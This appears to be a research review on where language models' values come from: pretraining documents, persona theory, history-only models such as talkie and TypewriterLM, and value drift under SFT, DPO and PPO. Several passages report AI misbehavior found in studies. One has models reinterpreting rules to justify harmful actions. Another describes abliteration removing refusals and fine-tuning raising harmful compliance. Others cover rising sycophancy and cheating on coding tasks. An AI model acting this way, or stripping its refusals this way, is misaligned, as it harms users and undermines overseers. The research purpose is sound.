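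| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on example answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

The documents totaled 41 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. But their advantage shrank as the number of SFT examples rose. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, SFT alone caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both approaches came close to zero. Enough ordinary post-training can evidently produce the same behavior, at least on this test.

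When the specification contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

### Values from the first token

Minder and colleagues introduced values even earlier. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents in a pretraining collection. By token count, half of these documents were harmful and half were benign. In each comment, the model judged the document up to that point against a written constitution. A special token marking the assistant's voice came before each comment. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

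The models in the main experiment had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another only during mid-training, and a third not at all. All received the same SFT on 300,000 short conversations, whose answers also expressed the constitution's values.

On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model with early comments chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the model without comments. The model with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other two models ranked learning and creativity highest. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the reduction in risky choices was only about 2 points.

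The researchers also removed from SFT every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while the model without comments never cited it. What the first model learned in pretraining therefore carried over to the finished assistant, although citing a principle is easier than acting on it.

This transfer depended on the post-training data. When Minder and colleagues used the same prompts with ordinary answers instead of answers that matched the constitution, the early comments no longer gave the model its advantage on the dilemmas. A base model can therefore learn values that its assistant version doesn't show. Evaluating only the assistant would miss them, and another round of post-training might bring them out.

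Refusals were easier to weaken than priorities. When the researchers removed the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, a procedure called abliteration, all the models lost most of their resistance to prompts that try to get around refusals. But the models with early comments kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas. After further training on chemistry texts, compliance with harmful requests on one test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, while the lead on values shrank but remained. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored both the refusals and the lead. A coherence-only method could therefore damage refusals even if it leaves priorities alone, so researchers need to test the two separately.

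Results differ on how well documents added late in training shape values. Tice and colleagues found that adding synthetic documents in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with misaligned choice rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2%, respectively. Minder and colleagues found that comments added in mid-training improved resistance to harmful requests but did not change the ranking of values. A likely reason is that the content differed. Tice and colleagues' documents showed AIs making choices much like those in the test, and Li and colleagues' documents explained the intended values at length. Minder and colleagues used brief comments on web pages, from which the model had to infer a general outlook.

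### Base models have already read about assistants

Even an untouched base model may have assistant norms, because the web now contains many chatbot transcripts and much discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues' filter for text about AI and fiction about hostile non-human minds flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. DeepSeek's base model was trained on many answers by OpenAI's models, and the base version of Llama 2 7B wrongly refused some requests.

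A recent base model may therefore have picked up some values from the post-training of earlier assistants. If it refuses a request, researchers can't tell from the refusal alone whether it is imitating a cautious person or an older chatbot. Researchers can avoid the problem by building a history language model, which is pretrained only on text written before a chosen date.

### Does post-training select a character or build one?

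*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the idea that values mostly come from pretraining. To predict text, a model has to learn how many kinds of people and fictional characters behave. Post-training then picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, and the model continues every conversation as that character would. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training on a response makes the model more likely to play the sort of character who would have given it.

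The studies of pretraining text fit this account well. Marks and colleagues also cite research on models' internal activity, which finds that many features of base models remain after post-training. One direction of activity separates assistant-like behavior from other behavior in post-trained models, and it already represents helpful, professional people in their base versions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) adds that base models encode emotion in a text as clearly as instruction-tuned models do. This is weaker support, because recognizing an emotion does not imply a disposition to act.

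Marks and colleagues also report evidence that something new appears in post-training. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stopped just before the result, and the model completed it with the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 such prompts, the base version gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The post-trained model's preference therefore affected the user's text, which the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, in which case the preference could still have come from a character learned in pretraining. They also cite studies that found some internal features only after post-training, including ones related to refusal. In one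 study, these were less than 1% of all features.

Critics question how much the theory predicts. A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* at LessWrong, an online forum, challenged one of its main examples, in which models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations. The theory's explanation is that malicious people write such code. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples looked deliberately harmful, and also cited a model that was trained on outdated bird names and then answered as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The commenter conceded that this case was harder to dismiss, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

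Another objection concerns reinforcement learning. In the discussion of *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a LessWrong essay, one participant argued that extensive training on verifiable rewards favors reasoning better than any found in human text. On this view, the training must strengthen new circuits at the expense of those that imitate people, and the new circuits may not share the Assistant's character. Another participant replied that the new circuits mostly serve mathematics or programming, and that goals would still come from traits learned in pretraining, such as diligence. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* suggests that a little reinforcement learning may look like selection, but a lot of it breaks that pattern. Marks and colleagues accept that their account may become less accurate as post-training grows. The pretraining experiments did not test this, because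 they all used SFT or DPO afterwards.

The selection view better explains the effects of small amounts of post-training, such as the cheese experiment, in which a few narrow preferences brought out a whole outlook that the model had already read about. But Minder and colleagues go too far when they conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. Their post-training was a single round of SFT. Large preference datasets nearly removed the difference between Llama and Gemma reward models, and enough SFT with written reasoning matched the effect of Li and colleagues' documents. A value that a base model has never met is also hard to find, since somebody on the web holds almost any view.

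Coherence-only training faces the same difficulty under both views, because a coherent reply needs a single speaker and every speaker has leanings. Training could preserve the mix of speakers, so that the model coherently answers one prompt as a conservative and the next as a socialist. Or it could make the model use one speaker for all replies, as developers of assistants usually do. This changes the values the model expresses, even if that speaker was already the most common one.

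## What happened when researchers built chat models without modern values?

Historians would like to question a model that reasons as people did in 1913, for example. To be useful, the model must answer coherently without expressing the norms of the 2020s. Several teams have built history language models for this purpose, pretraining them only on text from before a chosen date. If one of these models behaves like a modern assistant, the behavior must have come from misdated documents or from post-training.

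### Why ordinary chat data won't do

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tentatively concludes that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require pretraining on period prose, although having a modern model imitate the past would be cheaper. A contemporary model did not write in a consistent period style even when the prompt contained examples of period prose. Fine-tuned models fooled an automated judge, but people could still tell their output from authentic historical text.

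Modern models have also been trained on accounts of how events turned out. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare them to a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget the war that followed.

Pretraining on old text removes most of that knowledge, but the base model still has to learn to answer questions. The training examples for this usually come from present-day annotators or modern models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, rejected such data because it would bring in anachronistic knowledge and style, along with modern expectations of what a chat assistant should be like.

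Those expectations are hard to avoid because nobody in 1913 had a chat assistant, and few records of everyday conversation survive to replace the modern examples. A former teacher of 19th-century history made this point in *Trained LLMs exclusively on pre-1913 texts*, a discussion that iamwil started on the forum Hacker News. Transcripts of speech from the period mostly record formal occasions, such as court testimony and parliamentary debates.

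### Ranke-4B

In 2025, a University of Zurich team that includes Göttlich, Loibner and Voth announced Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. According to the project's description, when asked about the gravest dangers to peace, the 1913 version names tensions in the Balkans or Austro-German ambitions.

In the description, the team also states an aim close to that of coherence-only training, which was to build chatbots "while minimizing interference with the normative judgments acquired during pretraining". They called this "uncontaminated bootstrapping". During fine-tuning, the prompt describes the model as a person living in the cutoff year who should answer attentively, concisely and accurately. This avoids presenting the model as an AI assistant, but the person described still has several of an assistant's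 habits.

One reader suggested skipping training and beginning the prompt like a correspondence between a gentleman and a knowledgeable historian. The team had considered prompting the base model but decided the results would depend too much on the choice and order of examples in the prompt.

Accounts of the fine-tuning data differ. Göttlich and colleagues write that they pretrain and fine-tune their models only on texts available before the cutoff. A reader in the Hacker News discussion summed up the project's technical notes as "using GPT-5 and being careful". Both could be true if GPT-5 only selected or rearranged historical passages. If it wrote the answers, the fine-tuning data was partly modern. Another participant worried that a teacher model could pass on traits through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning* reports that in its experiments this effect depended on the teacher and student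 having similar base models.

### talkie

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, and its training text consists of 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They turned the base model into a conversation partner in three stages:

1. They made pairs of instructions and responses from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of fables, and used the pairs for SFT.
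2. They generated prompts for tasks such as summarizing a document or continuing a conversation. The model answered them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and DPO trained the model towards the ones that Claude preferred.
3. They had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie, kept the better ones and used these for a second round of SFT.

During the second stage, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on prompts held out from training. Claude also supplied the training signal, so some of the gain may come from talkie learning what Claude in particular rates highly.

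After preference training, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on today's websites. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie's behavior anachronistic, and they hope to use their own history models as judges instead.

The listicles are a fault of style, so they don't prove that talkie's opinions also changed. But if Claude tended to prefer answers that treated women as equals or declined to rank nations, DPO would reinforce those tendencies just as it reinforced the lists. Telling Claude to judge only how well an answer follows the prompt would reduce this risk but not remove it.

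### TypewriterLM and its borrowed words

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep all modern language out of the answers. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dated between 1700 and 1913. They argue that removing references to modern facts is not enough, because a modern model's word choice also brings modern influence into the data.

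Their solution is lexically grounded instruction tuning. Each response starts from a passage $p$ in a historical document. If $V(p)$ is the set of words in that passage and $A$ is a short list of function words, such as "the", "this" and "thou", then a response $y$ is acceptable only if

$$w \in V(p) \cup A \quad \text{for every word } w \text{ in } y$$

Any number in the response must also appear in the passage. A program discards responses that break this rule, with small allowances for changed word endings and scanning errors, such as a word split across two lines.

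Suppose the passage reads "A gentleman should always raise his hat to a lady." The response "A gentleman should raise his hat" passes, but "A man should greet a woman politely" fails because the passage doesn't contain "man", "greet", "woman" or "politely".

However, the rule restricts only vocabulary, so it can't by itself guarantee that a response keeps the view of its source. If a passage says "Women ought not to vote", the response "Women ought to vote" passes the check because it uses only words from the passage. Nothing suggests that the dataset contains reversals like this.

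Luo and colleagues built two datasets. The smaller one, modeled on LIMA, has 1,000 question-and-answer pairs and 30 dialogues. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the pairs to fit the historical answers, and people checked them for anachronisms. Half of the dialogues come from catechisms and from writers such as Lucian and Dickens. The other half are copied word for word from British parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864.

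For the larger dataset, the researchers used the 1,000 examples to train the base model, which had a 1913 cutoff, to write a question for any given answer. The model then wrote questions for a large number of historical answers. Another language model removed the incoherent question-answer pairs, leaving 287,860.

### Did the historical answers teach it to chat?

Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM mainly against GPT-1900, which was trained on text from before 1900 and then fine-tuned on answers that modern models had written freely. They selected 376 prompts that a historical model could plausibly answer, and GPT-4o-mini compared the replies. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons after training on the small dataset and 42.0% after training on the large one. If the two models were equally good, chance could easily produce the 46.5% result with 376 prompts, but not the 42.0% result.

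GPT-1900 has fewer than half as many parameters as TypewriterLM, and its base model did worse on tests of common sense and school science, so one might have expected TypewriterLM to win. Restricting TypewriterLM's answers to old words may have made them less helpful, or GPT-4o-mini may have preferred GPT-1900's more modern style. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

On 263 prompts with checkable requirements, such as a particular format, neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900. The version trained on the large dataset matched talkie on three of four measures, while the other version was significantly worse than talkie on all four. Historical answers can teach a base model to respond to questions about as well as modern answers do, at least among models that are weak by present standards.

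### Preserving values is different from removing them

None of the three teams tried to train a model without values. An etiquette manual tells people how to behave, a catechism teaches religious doctrine, and a speech in Parliament usually argues for one side. SFT on such examples also reinforces the judgments they contain.

Training would be value-free if none of its examples favored any stance. Training is value-preserving if it leaves the model's existing mix of stances unchanged, even if its examples contain many opinions. The two can conflict, because examples that look more neutral can change the model more. Suppose a base model trained on old text supports the British Empire in 80% of its replies, and fine-tuning moves it halfway towards the share of support in the training examples. If the examples are evenly balanced, support falls to 65%. If 80% of them support the empire, support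 stays at 80%.

Authentic historical examples won't automatically have the right balance of views. If 95% of the examples in this case supported the empire, support would rise to about 88%. Text from 1700 to 1913 also includes both defenders and opponents of slavery, so a developer who chooses speeches from one decade of parliamentary debates favors the views of the people who spoke in it. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) makes a similar point about talkie, whose texts come from various years up to 1930. One of the etiquette books used in its fine-tuning dates from 1859, before the American Civil War.

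Göttlich and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop they organized argued more broadly that history models are never neutral reconstructions of the past, because they depend on which documents survived, which ones libraries scanned and which languages dominate. Books in Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text. This limits what the model can show about public opinion in 1913, but it matters less for separating coherence from values, because post-training can preserve a base model's leanings whether or not they represent the period.

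### Where modern models took part

Both projects with a detailed published procedure used modern models for some of the work:

| Training data | Source of the answers | Source of the questions or prompts | Judge or filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, stage 1 | Old reference books | Made from the same books | None reported |
| talkie, stage 2 | talkie | Synthetic prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| talkie, stage 3 | Conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6 | The same conversations | Filter not specified |
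| TypewriterLM, small set | Words from pre-1913 passages | Claude Opus | A language model, then people |
| TypewriterLM, large set | Words from pre-1913 passages | TypewriterLM's base model | A language model |

Filtering with a modern model can change the balance of opinions in the training data even if the model writes none of the text. Suppose half of the candidate answers defend a custom and half attack it. If the filter keeps 40% of the first group and 60% of the second, then 60% of the training examples will attack the custom, all in authentic period language. For TypewriterLM, the filters assessed quality, coherence and whether an answer made sense on its own. None of these criteria is about opinions, but a modern model might rate an answer as more coherent if its reasoning is familiar.

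The wording of a question can have a similar effect. A passage about marriage could answer either "What are the duties of a wife?" or "Why did people think wives should obey?" The first question leads the model to state the norm as its own, while the second leads it to describe a belief other people held. TypewriterLM's base model wrote the questions for the larger dataset, which makes questions of the second kind less likely, although it learned to write questions from examples by Claude Opus.

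Human checks are also hard to scale. People reviewed the small dataset, but nobody could read 287,860 examples closely. Automated review may not be a reliable substitute, since Underwood and colleagues' automated judge accepted imitations that people could recognize.

### Tests of knowledge, not values

The published tests mostly check for knowledge of events after a model's cutoff. In a comment on the forum discussion, later retitled *History LLMs*, Göttlich said that the Zurich team dropped documents with doubtful dates and checked during training that Ranke-4B was learning facts from before the cutoff but not after it.

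Luo and colleagues tested several history models with 1,744 questions about historical events. The table gives the share of events about which each model could add at least one correct detail that was not in the question:

| Model | Before cutoff: base model | Before cutoff: chat model | After cutoff: base model | After cutoff: chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 8.8% | 53.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
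| TypewriterLM, small set | 6.1% | 20.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, large set | 6.1% | 20.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Chat training greatly improved the models' answers about their own past, but Claude's part in it seems to have added few modern facts. For talkie, the last column rose only from about 3 events to about 9 out of 1,025, and that could simply mean that the chat model was better at expressing what had already leaked into its pretraining text. But a judge can favor a modern attitude to marriage or religion without mentioning any later event, so this is little reassurance that Claude didn't pass on modern values.

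Another measurement shows how far chat training moved each model from its original language. Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising each model found descriptions of events, in bits per byte. A higher number means that the model gave the text a lower probability. These are the results for events before each model's cutoff:

| Model | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1.14 | 1.32 |
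| GPT-1900 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| TypewriterLM, small set | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| TypewriterLM, large set | 1.24 | 1.23 |

The small dataset changed TypewriterLM far more than the large one did. For an eight-letter word, the increase from 1.24 to 1.96 is equivalent to its probability falling from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000. Luo and colleagues had kept the dataset small partly to limit drift from the model's historical language. But they trained on it 15 times, compared with once for the large dataset, and this repetition may have caused the drift. The number of examples used in coherence-only training is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will change.

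This is the closest any of these projects has come to a before-and-after test of drift, but it measures predictions of short Wikipedia descriptions. No one appears to have published a direct comparison of a history model's stances, refusals or priorities before and after chat training. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might miss social values from after 1913, because finding them would require drawing out particular responses and judging each one.

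One leak shows how such values could get in. An early version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as having expanded freedom of choice by removing barriers to services and education. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to the journal of the US House of Representatives. The library catalog listed the series under its starting date, 1789, so volumes from the 1960s and later could pass the filter. The answer contained a modern view of segregation as well as a modern fact. Someone who tested only the finished chat model might have blamed post-training for that view, when it was already in the base model.

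A test of values would also have to use language the model understands. When Luo and colleagues rewrote modern questions about everyday situations in older prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 66% to 54%. A history model could therefore appear moderate because it misunderstood a questionnaire written in present-day political terms, especially before chat training.

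Luo and colleagues plan to add safety warnings and guardrails to future releases of TypewriterLM because the model can produce views that offend modern readers. If they build the guardrails through further training, they will deliberately change some of the values their method tried to keep. A separate output filter would leave the model's parameters unchanged.

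## At which stage of post-training do a model's expressed values change?

Bhatia and colleagues found that most of the change they reported in models' expressed values came during SFT, the same stage that teaches a base model to answer questions. This suggests that a developer can't get coherence alone simply by stopping post-training early. But the SFT data Bhatia and colleagues used leaned clearly towards certain stances, while most of the preference data that followed did not. When researchers used data with a clear lean in the later stages, expressed values changed during those stages too.

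### The size and speed of a drift

Bhatia and colleagues trained two Llama 3 base models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 8 billion. They saved copies during training and put the same 550 questions on 11 topics to each copy. For a stance $s$ on a topic (support, neutral or oppose), the drift magnitude is the change in its average probability $v$ between the start of a training stage, $t$, and its end, $t'$:

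$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

The drift time measures speed. It is the share of the stage's training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value:

$$\eta_s = \frac{\text{steps until the stance is near its extreme}}{\text{all steps in the stage}}$$

If support for immigration rises from 0.40 to 0.60 over 1,000 steps and is already close to 0.60 at step 100, the drift magnitude is 0.20 and the drift time is 0.10. The drift time means little for a stance that hardly changes, because almost any saved copy of the model may then fall within the interval.

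The scores don't seem to depend much on using GPT-4o as the judge. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with its labels on 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label to 93% of 25,000 answers.

### A large shift early in SFT

The researchers compared SFT on WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, with SFT on Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the neutral share by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training it on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15, so opposition must have fallen by about 0.16.

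Each model moved towards the stances in its training data. Among the sampled examples on the test topics, 72% of those from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive.

The WildChat run lasted about 6,000 steps, and the researchers saved a copy of the model every 500 steps. A drift time of 0.09 therefore falls at about the first saved copy, so the shift may have happened even faster than measured.

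The measurement before post-training is less certain than the one after it, because a base model's score depends on the prompt. Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" after the question and let the model write up to 256 tokens. Off-topic replies may have counted as neutral, but that is unlikely to explain the rise in neutrality after training on WildChat, since learning to stay on topic should have lowered the neutral share.

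The researchers checked that SFT had not damaged general abilities, but they did not score coherence. The stances changed during the same early steps in which a base model normally learns to answer, so the experiment can't show whether either could happen without the other.

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a larger study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also points to SFT. The team applied Gemini's usual SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining. In tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests and cheating on programming tasks, these models behaved very similarly to the released ones, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests concern refusals and priorities more than political stances, and the team warns that the result may not hold for other model families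 or future versions of Gemini.

### Does ordinary preference data leave values alone?

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained their models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO. Unlike DPO, SimPO doesn't use a frozen copy of the model. It trains the model to raise the preferred answer's average log-probability above the rejected one's by a set margin.

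They conclude that this training caused "minimal to no value drift", which they attribute to a small value gap between the chosen and rejected answers. In most pairs, the two answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. If both answers favor immigration, training the model to prefer the clearer one does little to change its stance.

Their own results for UltraFeedback show more movement than that conclusion suggests:

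| Method | Immigration: support | Immigration: oppose | Climate action: support | Climate action: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.27 | −0.03 |

SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18. The immigration shift was larger than the 0.15 increase from SFT on Alpaca, which the researchers count as a real change. With the same preference data, PPO and SimPO made models more favorable to immigration, while DPO mainly increased opposition to it.

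All three methods made neutral answers less common, possibly because the ratings reward helpfulness and an answer that avoids the question may seem less helpful. Training could then make a model more opinionated even if few pairs compare one opinion with another.

The stages are also hard to compare because they used different learning rates, which scale the size of each update. The rate for SFT was 40 times higher than for PPO and SimPO, and twice as high as for DPO. Smaller updates in the later stages could partly explain why expressed values drifted less there than during SFT.

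### When the two answers take opposite sides

To test whether the data was limiting the drift, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers with a large value gap. For each of 9,453 prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected.

The table shows how much the preferred stance on immigration gained in Llama-3-3B, depending on which SFT dataset came first:

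| Method | After WildChat, support preferred | After WildChat, opposition preferred | After Alpaca, support preferred | After Alpaca, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

DPO shifted the model's stances substantially in both directions. The researchers write that DPO only partly overcomes a stance set by SFT, but on abortion, after SFT on WildChat, it raised opposition by 0.90, which must leave opposition as the dominant stance.

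They also conclude that PPO largely preserves what SFT taught, because it penalizes movement away from the SFT model. The WildChat results fit this, and weakening the penalty allowed more drift. After SFT on Alpaca, however, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, more than DPO did. The paper reports identical Alpaca magnitudes for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-3B on every topic, so one set is probably a copying error, and these figures need confirmation.

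*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) provides independent evidence that preference methods can change values. The researchers used two-option questions about everyday decisions to train models towards one side of each of six cultural divides, such as individualism versus collectivism. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from a reward model all made the trained side increasingly dominant, even when the model had first leaned the other way. The shift carried over to topics held out of training and to free-form answers. The researchers ran SFT on three models but DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini and the reward-model method only on Llama 3.1, so the results can't rank the methods by strength.

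The models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt told them to, mostly because they failed to recognize which answer expressed the requested view. Extra training on recognizing this restored much of the lost ability and left the new default largely in place. A model's usual stance can therefore change separately from the range of stances it can express. A base model's range matters for coherence-only training. A test with only neutral questions would miss a loss of that range.

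### One mixture of opinions, five training paths

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used Pew Research Center survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differ. The pairs included Democrats and Republicans, as well as groups divided by education or religion. For each pair, they made 11 training sets with the same questions and number of examples, but varied the share of examples that used one group's answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

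The study used three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo 2 7B) and five training paths. One path was SFT alone, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, and only the last stage varied.

To score a model, they counted the questions on which it matched the first group, $n_1$, and the second group, $n_2$:

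$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

If 70% of the examples give Democratic answers and the model then matches Democrats on 85 questions and Republicans on 15, its agreement is 0.85, and training has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points. Averaging their results over the three models and three pairs of groups gives these figures:

| Training path | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on other questions |
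|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 points | −5 points |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 points | −7 points |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 points | −8 points |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4 points | −10 points |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +13 points | −9 points |

The highest possible average is 25 points, so SFT and DPO greatly exaggerated the imbalance. A negative number means the model leaned less than its training data did. On questions outside the training set, models still shifted towards the group that supplied more of the examples.

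Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that gives the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question is scored as choosing it every time. When Liu and colleagues compared full probability distributions instead, amplification fell for all five paths, most for SFT, but did not disappear. Training the models to write out reasoning before answering brought their agreement close to the share of opinions in the data.

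Liu and colleagues suggest that amplification was weak on the path from SFT to DPO to GRPO because DPO had made the models so confident that most of their answers to a question were identical. Identical answers earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from. The weak amplification therefore does not necessarily mean that GRPO reproduces opinions more faithfully.

### Why a second round of SFT can undo a preference

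Next, Liu and colleagues tried to remove preferences that models had already learned. They used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data (40% to 60% Democratic) brought every version to equal agreement. DPO on balanced data left the versions close to where they had started.

The two loss functions explain much of this. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and a share $p$ of the training data favors A. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of $p$, whatever it believed before. The DPO loss compares the model with its frozen starting copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and is lowest when

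$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With balanced data, $p/(1-p)$ equals 1, so ideal DPO keeps the model's original odds. A model that starts at 90% for A stays at 90% after ideal DPO but ends at 50% after ideal SFT on balanced data.

The same formula shows how DPO amplifies an imbalance in the preference pairs. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. If a model starts out undecided and 60% of the pairs favor A, the odds of A become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. If the model instead starts with odds of 22,000 to 1 for one answer, about 73% of the pairs would have to favor the opposing answer to undo that preference. Real training stops before it reaches the ideal solution, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't predict exact results.

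The SFT learning rate was also 40 times higher than the rate for DPO and GRPO, which may have made it easier for SFT to overwrite a preference. But a higher rate would not have solved the problem with balanced DPO, because the starting model already has the lowest possible loss on such data.

GRPO can't correct a model that gives the same answer in every attempt. Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were generally the hardest to correct. With SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions could not reach equal agreement under any final mixture. However, these models had received the original one-sided mixture in two stages instead of one, which probably made their preferences harder to remove.

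The path that amplified opinions least therefore also best preserved an existing preference. Preserving the model's leanings would be an advantage for coherence-only training, provided the model already has the right ones.

### Opinions that cancel are not absent

Liu and colleagues could not score their base models before training because the models, when asked to reply with an option number, chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, regardless of its content. The first round of SFT therefore had to teach the answer format. Its balanced data left most models with an agreement score close to 0.5, a convenient starting point for the later stages.

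This first stage looks a little like coherence training, because it teaches a model to answer without favoring either group overall. But every example contained an opinion, and balanced examples can still shift a model whose own answers are unbalanced, as in the earlier example about the British Empire.

A score of 0.5 can also come from either a model that is undecided on all 100 questions or one that firmly takes the Democratic side on 50 and the Republican side on the rest. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0, for equal probabilities, to 1, for certainty. After balanced training, confidence was below 0.25 in models trained with SFT alone. Models trained with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO had confidence above 0.9, so they held strong opinions that canceled out in the average.

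The first stage had lasting effects as well. In one test, the prompt told a model to ignore its earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer. Among models trained in two stages that ended up favoring Democrats, those with a neutral first stage switched on 39% of questions, compared with 14% for those that had favored Democrats from the start. Two models can therefore express similar values and differ in how firmly they hold them. (Student models also picked up these preferences from task data that contained no opinion questions.)

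### Different measures point to different stages

Stances on public issues are only one kind of value, and other measures change on their own schedules. For Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, the measure was how often a model keeps giving one answer when many would do. Asked for a random popular butterfly, the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B said "Monarch" every time. The share of 4,442 such prompts with one strongly dominant answer rose at every stage:

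| Olmo 3 7B | One dominant answer | Same answer also dominant when reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.8% | 9.8% |
| After SFT | 35.8% | 10.8% |
| After DPO | 46.2% | not stated |
| After RLVR | 51.5% | 12.6% |

Nearly all the growth came from answers that changed when the researchers put the question in a different everyday setting. These answers are arbitrary choices, not values, but they show why a test that uses only one wording can exaggerate how much training has changed a model. A stance that appears under only one wording may be equally shallow.

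A model's tendency to go along with a user's opinion is closer to a value. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested this in four openly published series of models and found that post-training increased agreement with the user in all of them. The sharpest rise was in Olmo 3.1 32B, from 19 to 42 points at the DPO stage, so this tendency was still changing after SFT.

The later stages, by contrast, had almost no effect on stereotyping. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical of two sentences. OLMo 2 1B did so for 59.1% of the pairs after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% late in RLVR.

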